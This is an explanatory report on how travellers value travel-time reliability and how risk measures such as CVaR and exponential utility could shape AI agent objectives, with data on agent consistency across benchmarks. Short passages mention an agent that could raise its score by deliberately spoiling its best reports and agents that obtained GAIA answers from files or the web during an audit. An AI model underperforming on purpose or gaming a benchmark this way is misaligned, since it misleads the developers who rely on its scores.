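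Governments still need to choose a ratio when they decide whether a road scheme is worth its cost. A 2009 review by Concas and Kolpakov, which Alemazkoor and colleagues cite, recommended 0.8 to 1 in ordinary circumstances and up to 3 for people who cannot be flexible about when they arrive. Scotland officially recommends 0.8, although its own estimate, from a small sample, was 0.3. If a scheme cuts the standard deviation of travel time by 5 minutes, that is worth as much as cutting the average by 4 minutes at a ratio of 0.8, but only 1.5 minutes at a ratio of 0.3.

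British railways use a different measure. According to Carrion and Levinson, train operators add a cost for average lateness at the destination to the cost of the scheduled journey time, and ignore early arrivals. This suits a service with a timetable, since passengers can look up when the train should arrive. But a value per minute of lateness can't be compared directly with a reliability ratio.

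### Why the estimates differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Suppose a driver would pay $10 to cut the standard deviation of her travel time by an hour, and her travel times are normally distributed. A researcher who uses the gap between the 80th and 50th percentiles will find that she values reliability at $11.88 an hour. One who uses the gap between the 90th and 50th percentiles will find $7.80, even though her preferences are the same.

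Carrion and Levinson correct for this by assuming a normal distribution, but the correction fails where long delays are common. On State Route 91, Small and colleagues found that travel times were fairly symmetrical until 7:30 and had a long tail of bad delays after that. The standard deviation peaked at about 7:45, while the gaps between percentiles peaked between 8:15 and 9:30. The choice of measure can therefore change both which trips seem least reliable and how much reliability seems to be worth.

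Estimates also depend on what else the model includes. In a 1999 survey that Carrion and Levinson describe, and in work by Noland and colleagues, the standard deviation of travel time had no detectable effect once the model included the costs of arriving early and late. An appraisal that counted both the cost of lateness and a full value of reliability would count much of the same harm twice.

The ratio can vary widely even on a single road, as the Interstate 10 results show. The central estimates imply a ratio of about 1.8 once converted to standard deviations. When Bento and colleagues fit one equation to all drivers, the ratio is 2.3. For the period after the signs went up, it is 1.1, because the value of reliability falls to $9.41 an hour. Drivers who can see the likely time saving have less reason to pay for protection against unknown delays. Alemazkoor and colleagues explain their Houston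 results the same way. However, the 1.1 estimate covers only 2,286 drivers and a little over two months.

Other differences in the ratio reflect real differences between trips. The step model predicts a lower ratio for people with flexible hours, and Concas and Kolpakov's recommendations follow the same pattern. Trip purpose also matters. In the Australian survey, non-commuters valued both time and reliability less than commuters did, but their reliability ratio was higher because the value they placed on time was lower by a larger proportion.

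Income affects dollar values more than ratios. If a driver's wage doubles and she becomes willing to pay twice as much for both time and reliability, the ratio between the two stays the same. Researchers therefore often report values as a share of the wage. Bento and colleagues estimated the value of time at 42% of the average wage and the value of reliability at 90%.

The evidence on income is mixed. In the 1999 survey, poorer respondents minded arriving early less than richer ones did. Another study in Carrion and Levinson's review found that low-income commuters would accept 0.6 minutes of extra travel to avoid a minute of arriving early, while high-income commuters with young children would accept none. *Equity Analysis of WSDOT's Toll Program* (Hallenbeck, Kitali and colleagues, 2023) found that households earning $60,000 to $125,000 were slightly over-represented in the toll lanes on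 State Route 167 compared with the region's population, and that the wealthiest households were under-represented.

### How much travellers differ from one another

An average can hide large differences between people who use the same road. A study of State Route 91 by Lam and Small, cited by Alemazkoor and colleagues, found that men valued reliability at $15.12 an hour and women at $31.91, based on the gap between the 90th and 50th percentiles of travel time. Carrion and Levinson describe a separate survey in which men chose the uncertain route more often than women. They also report that people with children put a higher cost on lateness than people without. If women more often have to collect a child on time, that could explain part of the difference between the sexes, rather than a greater dislike of risk.

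Bento and colleagues fitted their equation to each driver separately, so they could see how the values varied among drivers. The middle half of drivers had a value of urgency between $2.30 and $4.05 a trip and a value of time between $3.10 and $12.79 an hour. For reliability, the middle half ranged from −$1.43 to $30.79.

A negative value would mean a driver pays to make her trip less predictable. Most of the negative estimates are statistically indistinguishable from zero, and some drivers made only five trips, which is very little data for estimating three numbers. These ranges therefore include a lot of noise and probably exaggerate how much drivers differ, especially about reliability. The estimates for urgency are more certain. When Bento and colleagues assumed that all drivers valued time and reliability equally, the fixed sum had a standard deviation of $0.99 across drivers but only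 $0.16 across hours of the week.

The same person can also want different things on different days. About two-thirds of the drivers on Interstate 10 used the lane fewer than five times in ten months, as one would expect if they kept it for emergencies. Habits on State Route 91 were steadier. In the postal survey, 87% of those who reported their actual trips made the same choice on every day of the week, and about half had never got the electronic tag required for the express lanes. Someone without a tag can't use those lanes even on an urgent morning, so her absence from them reveals little about what she would pay that day.

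Given these differences, Small and colleagues find that charging different prices for different lanes would leave drivers with smaller and more evenly spread losses than a uniform toll, while still making much better use of the road. Drivers who care a lot about speed and reliability can pay for them, and the others keep a cheaper option.

### Applying a ratio to other services

Travellers often value a one-minute cut in the standard deviation of travel time about as much as a one-minute cut in the average, which means a reliability ratio of about 1, but the ratio varies. This uncertainty matters for some choices and not others. Someone choosing between a faster option and a steadier one can find the break-even ratio by dividing the difference in their averages by the difference in their standard deviations. Anyone whose own reliability ratio is higher than that is better off with the steadier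 option.

In the first example, the back road is 4 minutes slower than the motorway on average, but its standard deviation is 9 minutes smaller, so the break-even ratio is 4/9, or 0.44. Of the 17 study averages, 15 are higher than this, and travellers with those ratios would take the back road. With Scotland's own estimate of 0.3, they would take the motorway. The steadier of the bookkeeper's two agents saves her 4 minutes a week less on average, but its standard deviation is 38 minutes smaller, so the break-even ratio is 4/38, or about 0.11. She would choose the steadier agent with almost any ratio that researchers have found among travellers.

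Her ratio could still be lower than all of theirs, since she may not have a commuter's deadline. If she can do the accounts on any day and loses only the 40 minutes in a bad week, she has little reason to accept smaller average savings in exchange for more predictable ones. Her position is much closer to the commuter's if she has to file the accounts by Friday evening.

The value of urgency matters for any service with a pass mark or a deadline. Bento and colleagues point out that outside travel, too, a threshold can matter more than a small improvement, such as when a region has to meet an air quality standard. A ratio assigns the same value to every minute of standard deviation, whether or not it makes the difference between passing and failing. Valuing such a service requires knowing how often its results fall short and what users would pay to recover quickly when they do.

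## Objectives that penalise spread

A developer could turn a reliability ratio into an objective for an AI system by taking the average result and subtracting the ratio times the standard deviation. The rule is easy to compute, but it sometimes gives a higher score to an option that never does better than the alternative and often does worse.

Suppose three hypothetical agents draft reports for a consultancy, and each report is scored by its value to the firm. Agent A scores 100 with probability 0.9 and otherwise 0. Agent B always scores 85. Agent C scores 85 or 125 with equal probability. Their averages are 90, 85 and 105, and their standard deviations are 30, 0 and 20.

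### Subtracting spread from the average

The rule is

value = mean − k × standard deviation

With k = 1.5, A is worth 45, B 85 and C 75, so the firm would choose B. Yet C never scores less than B, and half the time it scores 40 points more. Those extra points raise C's average by 20, but they also raise its standard deviation by 20, so B is worth more than C whenever k is greater than 1. Some groups of travellers have reliability ratios above 1, so such values of k are plausible.

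Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, explains that the rule violates monotonicity, the requirement that an option never rank below another if it is at least as good whatever happens. This failure was one of the main reasons financial mathematicians drew up conditions for a "coherent" measure of risk. Grechuk, Malandii and colleagues (2025), in *The Risk Quadrangle in Risk Management, Optimization, Statistical Estimation, and Machine Learning*, still include the rule in their catalogue, partly because it has long been used and is closely tied to classical statistics.

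The flaw does little harm when most of the spread comes from bad surprises, as on a congested road. It matters more for an AI agent that occasionally does brilliant work. If a developer trained C on this rule with k = 1.5, the agent could raise its value from 75 to 85 by spoiling its best reports.

A common alternative subtracts a multiple of the variance:

value = mean − λ × variance

It comes from the economist Harry Markowitz's 1952 method for choosing investments, which picks the portfolio with the lowest variance among those with a high enough average return. With λ = 0.1, A is worth 0, B 85 and C 65. The rule therefore has the same flaw, which appears in this case whenever λ is greater than 0.05. The right λ also depends on the units. If the firm recorded scores as fractions instead of points out of 100, it would need a λ 100 times as large to get the same ranking.

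Variance does have the advantage of adding up across independent tasks, as it does across independent delays on a trip. Suppose the firm needs 100 reports and each succeeds or fails independently. A's total then averages 9,000 with a standard deviation of 300, so with k = 1.5 it is worth 8,550, compared with 8,500 for B. The standard deviation rule therefore ranks B higher for each report but A higher for the whole batch, while the variance rule gives the same ranking in both cases.

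### Measuring only the bad results

The firm could avoid penalising good surprises by setting a floor, such as requiring 90% of reports to score at least 80. All three agents would pass, but so would an agent that scored 100 on 90% of reports and did 10,000 points' worth of damage with the rest. As Rockafellar points out, a floor of this kind doesn't distinguish between an inconvenient failure and a disastrous one.

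CVaR does, because it averages the results in the worst cases. For the worst 10%, A scores 0, while B and C both score 85. C's better reports have no effect on its CVaR. A fails on 10% of its reports, so its worst 20% are half failures and half successes, which gives a CVaR of 50. A beats B only if the firm averages over more than the worst two-thirds of results.

Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a way to calculate CVaR without first identifying the worst cases. If X is a cost and p is the share of worst cases,

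CVaR = the minimum over c of { c + (1/p) × average of max(X − c, 0) }

Here c is a threshold, and max(X − c, 0) is how far X exceeds it. Raising c by one unit adds 1 to the total and subtracts 1/p times the chance that X is above c. These amounts are equal when that chance is p, so the best threshold separates the worst share p of outcomes from the rest. The formula makes CVaR much easier to optimise because a computer can estimate the average from samples and adjust the threshold along with the decision. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) uses CVaR to train language models to avoid rare toxic outputs.

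If costs follow a normal distribution, CVaR is the average plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation: 1.40 for the worst 20%, 1.75 for the worst 10% and 2.67 for the worst 1%. Rockafellar and Uryasev conclude that, when returns are normal and the required average return is a binding limit, minimising variance and minimising CVaR give the same portfolio. The choice between variance and CVaR matters when results are far from normal, as the scores of A and C are.

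CVaR can also be read as a precaution against wrong probabilities. The CVaR of the worst 10% is the lowest average the firm could get if any outcome might be up to ten times as likely as the firm thinks. Agent A could then be certain to fail, so its CVaR is 0. This is useful if developers have seen too few failures to estimate their rate well.

The drawback of CVaR is that a few extreme results can dominate the estimate. Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, show that adding an arbitrarily small chance of an extreme loss can change CVaR by any amount, while a percentile hardly moves. Suppose a developer runs an agent 200 times, and in one of the failed runs it deletes a database and scores −1,000 instead of 0. The average falls by 5 points and the CVaR of the worst 10% falls by 50. Shapiro and Li note that some authors count this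 sensitivity as an advantage, since large losses should matter. But it also means a developer needs many test runs to compare two agents by CVaR.

### Reshaping utilities or probabilities

Expected utility theory handles spread through the shape of the utility function. A convenient choice is exponential utility:

u(x) = 1 − e^(−ax)

The number a sets how risk-averse the user is. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, because adding the same amount to every outcome never changes which gamble she prefers. To express the result in points, one can calculate the certain score that she would value as much as the gamble:

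certain equivalent = −(1/a) × ln(average of e^(−ax))

With a = 0.02, the certain equivalents of A, B and C are 75.3, 85 and 101.1. Every utility function that rises with the score ranks C above B, since C is equally likely to match B's score or exceed it. The certain equivalent approaches the average as a approaches zero, and the worst possible result as a grows without limit. For normally distributed results, it equals the mean minus a/2 times the variance, so exponential utility justifies the variance rule in the case where that rule is safe.

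*Metro 3 in Brussels under uncertainty* (2025), an analysis of how a new metro line would affect travel times, applies the same idea to public transport. In its version, the harm done by an extra minute doubles with every 20 minutes of travel. For a traveller who weighs time this way, the motorway from the first example is as bad as a trip that always takes 32.0 minutes, and the back road is as bad as one that always takes 34.0. This traveller would choose the motorway, unlike the commuter with a 9:00 shift.

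One difficulty with exponential utility is that the same value of *a* has to cover both small and large stakes. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), which recommends this function for an AI's attitude to its own resources, gives an example with *a* set to one millionth per dollar. That agent values a 50% chance of $2,001 at about $1,000, almost its average payoff. But it would prefer a certain $700,000 to a 50% chance of any sum, however large.

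Rank-dependent utility changes the weights on outcomes instead. The economist John Quiggin proposed it in 1982 to describe how people choose, and in 2013 the philosopher Lara Buchak defended a version of it, risk-weighted expected utility, as rational. To apply it, start with the utility of the worst outcome. Then, for each better outcome in turn, add the improvement in utility multiplied by a weight:

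value = u(x₁) + r(p₂) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(p₃) × [u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + …

Here x₁ is the worst outcome, p₂ is the chance of getting x₂ or better, and so on. The function r rises from 0 to 1. If r(p) = p, the formula reduces to expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of an improvement adds a quarter of the improvement's utility. With this r, and utility equal to the score, A is worth 0.81 × 100 = 81, B is worth 85, and C is worth 85 + 0.25 × 40 = 95.

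| Rule | A | B | C | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 90 | 85 | 105 | C |
| Mean minus 1.5 standard deviations | 45 | 85 | 75 | B |
| Mean minus 0.1 times the variance | 0 | 85 | 65 | B |
| CVaR of the worst 10% | 0 | 85 | 85 | B and C tie |
| Exponential utility, a = 0.02 | 75.3 | 85 | 101.1 | C |
| Risk-weighted utility, r(p) = p² | 81 | 85 | 95 | C |

Every rule except the plain average ranks B above A, though for different reasons. Only the two that subtract a measure of spread rank B above C.

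### The commuter's CVaR

The commuter in the step model already uses a mixture of the average and CVaR, although she is only minimising her expected cost. Let T be her travel time and D the time she allows. Each minute of travel costs her α, each minute early β and each minute late γ. Since the minutes early equal D − T plus the minutes late, Fosgerau and Karlström rewrite her total cost as

cost = (α − β)T + βD + (β + γ) × max(T − D, 0)

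Now take the average, and write p for β/(β + γ), her best chance of being late:

average cost = (α − β) × mean of T + β × { D + (1/p) × average of max(T − D, 0) }

The expression in braces is Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, with D as the threshold. The commuter chooses D to make it as small as possible, and its minimum is CVaR. Combining the two formulas therefore gives

lowest average cost = (α − β) × (mean travel time) + β × (average travel time in the worst share p of trips)

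With α = 2, β = 1 and γ = 4, her cost is the average travel time plus the average of the worst fifth of trips (the CVaR). For Route A, which averages 30 minutes with a standard deviation of 10, this is 30 + 44.0 = 74.0, as before. For Route B it is 34 + 36.8 = 70.8. The worst fifth of trips carry 60% of the total weight because they make up a fifth of the average and all of the CVaR.

Her choices of route therefore match a rank-dependent rule that gives extra weight to bad trips, even though she has no taste for certainty.

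This form also explains how a reliability ratio can lead to the wrong choice between B and C. The ratio of 0.70 applies to normally distributed delays. For a coin toss, the worst fifth of results lie exactly one standard deviation below the average, so the ratio is β/α, or 0.5. It would reach 1 only if a minute of waiting at work were as bad as a minute of driving. At 0.5, a user with the commuter's costs would value C at 95, halfway between its average of 105 and its CVaR of 85, and would prefer it to B. Anyone applying evidence from travel to AI agents should transfer the costs of being early and late, then recalculate the value of spread for the agents' own distribution of results.

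A utility function over travel time alone cannot represent her preferences either. *The cost of travel time variability* proves that no measure of this cost can come from both scheduling preferences and a fixed function of travel time. The same travel time can affect her differently on her two routes. She allows 38.4 minutes on Route A and 35.7 on Route B, so a 37-minute trip makes her early on Route A and late on Route B.

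### Modelling costs or adding a penalty

Developers can account for a user's dislike of spread by estimating how much surprises harm her and maximising expected value, or by adding a penalty on spread itself. Transport economists face the same choice. Fosgerau and Karlström contrast models of travellers' schedules with models that assume travellers dislike uncertainty in its own right.

Suppose the consultancy estimates how much it loses from a failure beyond the report itself. If a failure creates extra work equivalent to 30 points, A is worth 90 − 0.1 × 30 = 87 and beats B. If it loses the firm a client worth 100 points, A is worth 80 and B wins. The two are equal when the additional loss is 50 points. The firm can ask its staff and clients whether failures do more harm than that, which is much easier to answer than what k should be. If it later adds a check that catches failed reports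 in time, it can lower its estimate of the loss and recalculate, whereas a penalty on spread would stay the same.

Rockafellar describes a general method of this kind, in which the penalty becomes steeper as the result worsens past successive thresholds. For example, a report might cause only annoyance if it is an hour late, but a contractual fine if it is a day late. As long as worse results always receive larger penalties, a system that maximises expected value can never choose B over C. But he says it is hard to predict how a given set of penalties will affect the results of a system that minimises them.

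Using both methods risks counting the same harm twice. Suppose a planner calculates that Routes A and B cost the commuter 74.0 and 70.8, including the harm from lateness, and then adds the value of reliability, 1.4 for each minute of standard deviation. The totals become 88.0 and 73.6, and Route B's advantage rises from 3.2 to 14.4. The planner would then recommend Route B even if it averaged 41 minutes, although the commuter would stop choosing it at 35.6. A developer makes the same mistake by including the user's losses in the reward for a failed task and then subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation to cover those losses again.

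On the other hand, a model of costs may omit some of them, as the Swedish survey by Börjesson and colleagues suggested. Fosgerau reports that their estimate of the value of reliability was 5 to 10 times higher when it came from choices between trips with different risks of delay than when it came from choices between trips with stated departure times. The two sets of questions differed in other ways, but a later study again found a large gap with questions that were identical except for the departure times. The value of average travel time was about the same under both methods.

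Besides anxiety and the effort of planning, the way people answer surveys could explain part of the gap. Fosgerau suggests that respondents who see a departure time may assume they could rearrange their day around it, which would reduce the value they appear to place on avoiding lateness. *Valuations of travel time variability* also notes that it is hard to present a distribution of travel times clearly, particularly its rare long delays. Fosgerau concludes that researchers must give up either the theory or a literal reading of the survey answers.

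A sensible compromise is to model the losses that users can identify and add a penalty only for what those losses fail to explain. The developer would have to estimate that penalty with the modelled losses already included, because a reliability ratio from a study that left them out covers both the losses and the remainder. The remainder may be small for a one-off errand with a clear deadline, but it could be larger for someone who lies awake wondering whether the agent has finished.

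### Plans that change midway

Some objectives lead an agent to make a plan and then abandon it, even though nothing unexpected has happened. *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Time-Consistent Risk Measures* (2023) defines the property that rules this out. If two plans are the same until some future date, and one will rank at least as high as the other on that date, it should not rank lower today. Evaluating whole tasks by CVaR violates this condition.

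Suppose an agent prepares accounts, and its developer wants to maximise CVaR for the worst 20% of jobs. The data import works four times in five, and the job then scores 100. When it fails, the agent can either enter the data by hand, which always scores 40, or retry with a different tool, which is equally likely to score 80 or 20.

Before the job starts, failed imports make up exactly the worst 20% of cases, so the objective depends on their average score. That average is 50 if the agent retries and 40 if it enters the data by hand, so it plans to retry. If the import then fails and the agent applies the same rule to the outcomes still possible, the worst 20% of retries score 20, while entering the data by hand scores 40. The agent therefore enters the data by hand, and the developer gets a CVaR of 40 over all jobs instead of 50.

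The problem is hard to avoid with measures like CVaR. Shapiro and Li explain that, among coherent measures that depend only on the probabilities of the results, only the average and the worst case can be built up from measures of the same kind applied at later stages. They stress that consistency depends on how one measures risk at each later stage. Under mild conditions, they can construct later measures that keep a given plan optimal, but they have to tailor these measures to the plan.

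The simplest remedy is to set the threshold in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula at the start and leave it unchanged. With a threshold of 100, retrying falls short by 50 points on average and entering the data by hand falls short by 60, so the agent still retries after the import fails. But it has to keep track of the threshold and how the job has gone so far. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) notes that the best plan under such an objective generally can't depend only on the current situation.

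This is also why the commuter doesn't change her mind. Her threshold is the time she has allowed for the trip, which she can't revise once she has left home. If she reaches a possible short cut halfway, she compares the expected penalties for being early or late for work rather than recalculating the CVaR of the rest of the trip.

Alternatively, the developer can apply a risk measure at every step, working backwards from the end. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) cites a proof that, under standard conditions, time-consistent measures must have this form. The agent would then plan from the outset to enter the data by hand. However, this method adds caution that builds up over time. An agent that considers the worst 20% at each of two steps can end up giving all the weight to outcomes with a combined probability of 4%. After five steps,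 the figure is 0.03%. An agent that takes hundreds of steps could come close to planning for the worst case.

A developer might also want to train a single agent that adjusts its caution to each user and tracks the remaining risk as it works. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) shows that one such method can't always succeed. In its example, users who care about the worst 25%, 50% and 75% of cases each need a different action in the same situation, even though the agent's running measure of risk is the same for all three.

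Expected utility avoids the problem, because a plan that maximises average utility at the start also maximises it in every situation the plan might lead to. With exponential utility and a = 0.02, retrying is worth 41.5 and entering the data by hand is worth 40, both before the job and after the import has failed.

### The dispute over expected utility

Clatterbuck and colleagues divide the arguments for maximising expected utility into those based on axioms of rational choice and those based on long-run results. The most disputed axiom is independence, the principle that any part two gambles have in common should not affect which one a person prefers.

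Many people violate expected utility theory in a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Offered a certain $1 million or a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, most take the certain million. Offered an 11% chance of $1 million or a 10% chance of $5 million, most choose the $5 million option. In both cases, choosing the option with a chance of $5 million means giving up an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million. The remaining 89% pays $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second, whichever option people pick, so no set of utilities fits both answers.

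Risk-weighted utility can fit the usual choices in the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, but they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Suppose nothing has a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 2, and each step up in utility is weighted by r(p) = p², where p is the chance of getting at least that much. The certain million is then worth 1 and the gamble 0.99. In the second choice, the 11% chance of $1 million is worth 0.012 and the 10% chance of $5 million is worth 0.020.

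Defenders of expected utility reply that someone with these preferences can lose money for nothing. Suppose she holds the gamble and pays a dollar to swap it for the certain million. A draw then decides whether she is in the 89% of cases where both options pay $1 million. If she is not, she can keep her million or take a 10-in-11 chance of winning $5 million. That chance is now worth 1.65 to her, so she pays another dollar to swap back. She has paid two dollars to return to the gamble she started with, and she would have wasted one dollar if the draw had gone the other way. Forethought cites immunity to such schemes as a reason to prefer exponential utility to rank-dependent rules. Someone who foresees the second swap can refuse the first, but she is then left with the gamble. She can avoid this only if she can commit herself to keeping the million.

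Buchak replies that a rational person's utilities (how much they want each outcome) and probabilities (how likely they think it is) don't settle everything they have to decide. They must also decide how much the chance of doing very well should count against the danger of doing badly, and Buchak sees no reason why everyone must do this by taking the average. On this view, the independence axiom is too strict. The common 89% matters because it makes the million certain in one choice, while neither option in the other choice offers a certain prize. If it is legitimate to care about certainty, preferring the certain million is no more a mistake than Kate's preference for the restaurant where she can book a table.

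The long-run argument is that gains and losses even out over many choices. If the consultancy orders 100 independent reports, A beats B in total about 93% of the time. This is a good reason for the firm to use A if it cares only about the total. It is less persuasive for a client who needs one report and has a 10% chance of getting nothing, or for a firm whose reports all fail together from the same software fault.

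The argument does not affect exponential utility. A user with a = 0.02 prefers B for one report and still prefers it for 100 independent ones. Forethought considers this an advantage, because an AI with such preferences would have no reason to become less cautious when it expected to face the same choice many times. For the consultancy it would be a disadvantage, because it would mean giving up 500 points on average to avoid a 7% chance of doing no better than B.

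Buchak's approach also avoids Rabin's result, in which refusing small gambles commits an expected-utility maximiser to absurd caution about large ones. Someone who values each extra dollar equally but gives an even chance of improvement a weight of 0.48 would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $105. She would still accept an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning more than $2,167. This is closer to how people behave, provided she considers each gamble separately from all the other risks in her life.

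## How variable AI agents are

Applying any of these rules to an AI agent requires knowing how its results vary, and most published test scores don't show that. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, typically report the share of tasks an agent completes successfully when it tries each one once.

### Running the same task again

One remedy is to run every task several times and report two figures. Pass@k is the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the share on which all k succeed. If an agent has probability p of succeeding at a task and its attempts are independent, its chances on that task are

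at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

k successes in k attempts = p^k

An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks and never solves the rest scores 60% on both pass@5 (at least one success in five runs) and pass^5 (success in all five). An agent with a 60% chance of solving each task on any run has a pass@5 of 99% and a pass^5 of 8%. Pass@k suits a user who can recognise a good result and retry until she gets one, and pass^k suits one who needs every run to work.

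The first results from τ-bench, a simulated customer service desk, came out in 2024. Sierra, which developed it, reports that agents based on GPT-4 succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks, and on only about 25% when they had to succeed at the same task all eight times. Agents with a 50% chance of success on every task would have managed 0.4%, so many of the GPT-4 agents' successes must have come from tasks they could do almost every time.

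Rabanser and colleagues summarise repeated runs in a single score, outcome consistency. For each task they take the observed success rate p, calculate

(2p − 1)²

and average the results over all tasks. The formula compares the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), with its largest possible value, 0.25. With five runs, a task scores 1 if they all agree, 0.36 if one differs from the rest, and 0.04 if they split three to two, as the airline's refund agent did. An agent that always fails therefore scores as well as one that always succeeds. Five runs are also few enough for chance agreement to inflate the score: an agent that tossed a coin on every task would average 0.2, not 0.

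An earlier version of the formula gave 0 to every task on which the runs disagreed. Four readers spotted the mistake, and Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public dashboard, now uses the corrected version. The old scores are still useful because they equal the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. In March 2026, that share ranged from 31% to 77% across 13 agents on Princeton's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench. Even the most consistent agent had mixed results on 6 of the 26 tasks.

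### Costs, methods and confidence

Two successful runs can still differ in what they cost. Rabanser and colleagues divide the standard deviation of each resource, such as time or money, by its mean, average these ratios, and convert the average to a score:

resource consistency = e^(−average ratio)

Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, file handling and several steps of reasoning, lists scores from 0.54 to 0.77. The lowest score corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 62% of the mean, and the highest to roughly 26%. Rush-hour travel times in central Stockholm vary by similar proportions.

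Agents also vary in how they reach a result. From run to run, they tend to choose the same kinds of action but change the order. Consistency scores range from 0.77 to 0.90 for the mix of actions and from 0.58 to 0.78 for their sequence. This variation matters to anyone who has to audit the work, though it may not matter to a user who only wants the answer.

Rabanser and colleagues measure something close to forecastability by asking the agent after each task how confident it is, from 0 to 100. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate. If an agent is perfectly calibrated, results given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success came with higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. At 0.5, the confidence ratings are no better than chance at telling successes from failures, and at 1, every success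 has a higher rating than every failure.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence every time. Its calibration is perfect, but its ratings don't help a user decide which results to check. A second agent with the same success rate reports 95% confidence on every success and 30% on every failure. Its calibration is slightly worse, but its user could catch every mistake. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between confidence and result, reflects both calibration and how well confidence separates successes from failures. It is 0.21 for the first agent and 0.03 for the second.

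Agents give these ratings only after they finish a task. Users can therefore use them to decide which results to trust, but would need full forecastability to decide which tasks to hand over. Rabanser and colleagues chose self-assessment because most users of commercial models have no practical alternative.

### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 GAIA questions and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out 24 other airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Each model attempted each task five times. Where possible, they set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero.

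They then changed the conditions by using five paraphrases of each instruction, written by GPT-4o, making tools fail with a probability of 20%, and altering data formats. Robustness is accuracy under the changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. Overall reliability is the average of three scores: consistency, robustness, and one minus the average squared gap between confidence and result. The researchers report safety separately because a rare disaster might barely change an average.

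The table shows six of the tracker's 15 agents, with scores averaged over the two benchmarks. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 shows which row is that model's.

| Agent | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Most consistent outcomes | 79.0% | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
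| Most reliable overall | 74.6% | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.1% | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Least consistent outcomes | 50.3% | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Least accurate | 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.57 |

Across models released over 24 months, accuracy climbed steadily while overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench but hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that agents can behave consistently more easily with τ-bench's fixed set of actions than on the open web, which GAIA uses.

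Calibration clearly improved, especially in Anthropic's Claude models, but consistency barely did. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. Even on τ-bench, users of most models would have done no better by setting aside the lowest-confidence results than by setting aside results at random.

Agents handled broken tools well but reworded questions less well. On GAIA, they kept between 66% and 100% of their normal accuracy when questions were paraphrased. Rephrasing a research question can lead an agent to start an entirely different search, while a rephrased airline request still has the same few valid actions.

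Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between runs. The pattern may also arise partly because weak models fail consistently. One agent answered only 25.7% of GAIA questions correctly but scored 0.82 for both outcome consistency and overall reliability. Few clients would call it more reliable than GPT-5.5, which answered 62.8% correctly but scored 0.60 for consistency and 0.79 for reliability.

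The main comparison between accuracy and reliability also needs some caution, because the two scales differ. Robustness was high for nearly every agent, old or new, which leaves overall reliability little room to rise. By contrast, an overconfident agent improves its calibration score just by being right more often, since an agent that always claims to be 100% confident gets a calibration score equal to its accuracy. Every agent was badly overconfident on τ-bench, so some of the progress there may come from higher accuracy alone. The flat results for outcome consistency and for discrimination on GAIA are better evidence that predictability lags behind accuracy.

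Rabanser and colleagues also acknowledge that they used only two benchmarks, with one set of supporting software for each, and relied on a language model to judge safety. Setting the temperature to zero may also overstate consistency if an agent needs some randomness to reach its best accuracy. An audit found that agents could sometimes obtain GAIA's answers from a file in their working directory or from copies on the web. The researchers closed these routes before publishing the final results. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns more generally that rankings of agents shift with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty and the judge. Gupta (2026), in *ReliabilityBench*, also combines repeated runs with reworded tasks and tool faults, so the approach is spreading. But in late November 2026 the tracker still covered the same 15 agents, the newest from May.

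### Longer tasks

For newer models, the best-known measure is the time horizon from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff time human experts on software tasks, run an agent six times on each task, and fit a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time the experts took. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time, and the 80% horizon is defined in the same way. The curve is logistic and can be written as

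ln(p / (1 − p)) = s × ln(h / t)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and s is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If s is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. If s is 0.5, it is a sixteenth. The ratio between the two horizons therefore indicates how much a user can learn about an agent's chances from the length of a task.

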